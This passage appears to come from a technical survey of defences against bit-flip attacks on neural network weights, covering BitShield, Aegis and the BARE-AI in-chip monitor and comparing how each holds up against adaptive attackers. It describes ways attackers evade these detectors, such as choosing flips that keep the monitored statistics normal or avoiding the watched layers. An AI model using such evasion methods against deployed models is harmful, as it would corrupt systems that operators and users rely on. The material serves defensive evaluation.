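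The overall mitigation rate of 97.51% includes 2,434 attempts in which the attacker found no usable bits and never launched an attack. This is a benefit if the defence caused the shortage, but it isn't detection. The attacks on the weights also aimed only to reduce general accuracy. An attack that changed the answer for one image would count as a failed attack in this test, even if that was the attacker's goal.

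BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average. With the chosen limits, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images in the two networks examined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that specially designed inputs might trigger the guard, but point out that they can't cause a deliberate crash, because inputs don't change the code. False alarms would still waste time if the operator reloaded the model after each one.

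### Making the network harder to attack

Wang and colleagues object that integrity checks generally need a trusted process to monitor the model continuously, which isn't practical on many devices. Aegis needs no such process. It makes the attacker's bit flips less likely to affect the answer, but doesn't detect corruption.

Aegis attaches small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers so that the network can classify an input before it reaches the last layer. For each input, Aegis picks three to five exits at random and uses the first one that gives its top class a probability above a set threshold, which is between 80% and 95% depending on the network. If none does, it uses the last exit picked. An attacker who corrupts only the final layer will therefore leave many inputs unaffected.

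Wang and colleagues also train the internal classifiers on simulated attacks. They flip the most sensitive bits in a copy of the network, run training images through it, and train the classifiers to give the correct label from both the damaged and the intact hidden values. The original network's weights stay the same.

The tests included attackers who knew how Aegis worked and targeted all its exits with up to 50 flips. Their success rates ranged from 10.2% to 60.8% across three types of targeted attack and eight combinations of network and data set. The average was 36%, compared with about 83% for unprotected networks. The random choice of exits was important. On a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100, one attack succeeded every time against a version with fixed exit rules and no training on simulated flips, but only 26.4% of the time against Aegis. In tests of another attack, training on simulated flips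 lowered success rates by about 4 to 18 percentage points more than random exits alone.

Aegis lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. It raises no alarm, so corrupted weights stay in memory until another check finds them. Because Aegis is randomized, two fault-free runs may use different exits and give different labels, which makes re-execution harder to interpret. Checking a signature of the weights avoids this problem and would complement Aegis better than a second run.

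### A monitor inside the chip

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) puts the verifier inside the accelerator chip. Hardware counters summarize each layer's activations with statistics such as their mean, variance, entropy and share of values near zero. A trained classifier called PULSE uses these statistics to detect attacks on the model.

If PULSE raises an alarm, the system calculates how far each layer has moved from a stored profile of the intact network:

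shift = (1/k) Σ |vⱼ − cⱼ| / (cⱼ + δ).

Here vⱼ is one of the layer's k current statistics, cⱼ is its stored value, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the share of values near zero falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the variance rises from 2 to 3, each has changed by 50%, so the shift is about 0.5. In layers with unusually large shifts, the system replaces any weight too far from the layer's normal mean with that mean.

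Detection depends on which part of a floating-point weight the attacker changes:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Fraction flips usually do the least damage. Across the tests on language models, detection accuracy ranged from 74% to 95%.

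These results come from a software version of PULSE that ran on a GPU and combined three large classifiers. The chip would use a much smaller neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. Rahaman and colleagues estimate from a circuit design that the complete monitor would add less than 4% to chip area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to running time. They report no detection rate for the small network. They also list the loss among the most useful features, but calculating it normally requires the correct label, and they don't explain how the chip would obtain the loss.

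The repair worked well after some attacks, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to the original 75.3%. But after 100 sign flips in the largest weights of a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. This is probably because layer means are usually close to zero, so a large weight is about equally far from the mean before and after its sign changes, and the filter can't distinguish a flipped weight from a healthy one of the same size. For the same reason, a false alarm could lead the system to overwrite healthy weights, and the verifier itself would then cause persistent corruption.

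Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker who can flip the model's weights can't use the same method on the PULSE monitor. The weights are in ordinary DRAM, where Rowhammer works. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which fit into on-chip memory that uses different cells and that user programs can't address. Because the monitor is so small, protecting it further with two more copies and a majority vote would enlarge the smallest accelerator in the study by less than 4%.

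This is a strong argument against Rowhammer, but not against voltage glitches and lasers, which are also in the paper's threat model and can disturb on-chip circuits. Rahaman and colleagues exclude attackers who control the trusted firmware or can physically probe the chip, and they did not attack the monitor in their tests.

An attacker can also leave the monitor alone and choose bit flips that it will miss. Rahaman and colleagues tested attacks that selected bits and inputs to keep the monitored figures close to normal. Detection accuracy was 94.3% on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B, an attention-based image model. They don't report how much damage the attacks did, so the severity of the missed ones is unclear. Detection was also much better than for fraction flips, so the simulated attackers may not have found the changes that are hardest to detect, or may have needed larger changes to do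 any harm.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Testing a verifier against an attacker who ignores it measures how well it catches ordinary attacks, but not how easily an attacker could evade it. A fair test gives the attacker the verifier's design, trained parameters and thresholds. The defender may withhold only what would stay secret in practice, such as the order in which HASHTAG reads the weights. The attacker then searches for damaging changes that avoid detection, and may alter the verifier where the threat model allows it.

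A test of a detector should report the damage an attack does as well as the detection rate, because an attacker can evade any detector by making harmless changes. It should also report the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything will catch every attack. The test should cover the attacker's likely goals too, because a defence against general loss of accuracy may fail to stop a change meant to make the network misclassify one image.

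The published tests meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Defence | Did the attacker try to defeat it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDyve | No, the attack ignored the checker model | not tested |
| Classifier over sensitive weights | Yes, by avoiding up to two watched layers | every attack succeeded undetected |
| HASHTAG | No, only the ordinary attack | not tested |
| NeuroPots | Yes, with four evasive attacks on the weights | all detected |
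| RetryTrigger | No, only random faults | not tested |
| BitShield | Yes, including attacks on its own code | 0% of code attacks and 7.48% of weight attacks succeeded |
| Aegis | Yes, by aiming at all exits | 10.2% to 60.8% succeeded |
| BARE-AI | Yes, but without attacking the monitor | 93.8% to 94.3% detection accuracy |

Chen and colleagues report mitigation rates against informed attacks on the weights of 100% for NeuroPots, 92.52% for BitShield and 63.76% for Aegis. Their comparison seems to combine figures from separate papers, because 63.76% is the average of the results that Wang and colleagues published for their own informed attackers. The attackers in the Aegis tests tried to force a particular wrong label, while those in the BitShield tests only had to lower overall accuracy, so the ranking doesn't show which defence is harder to defeat.
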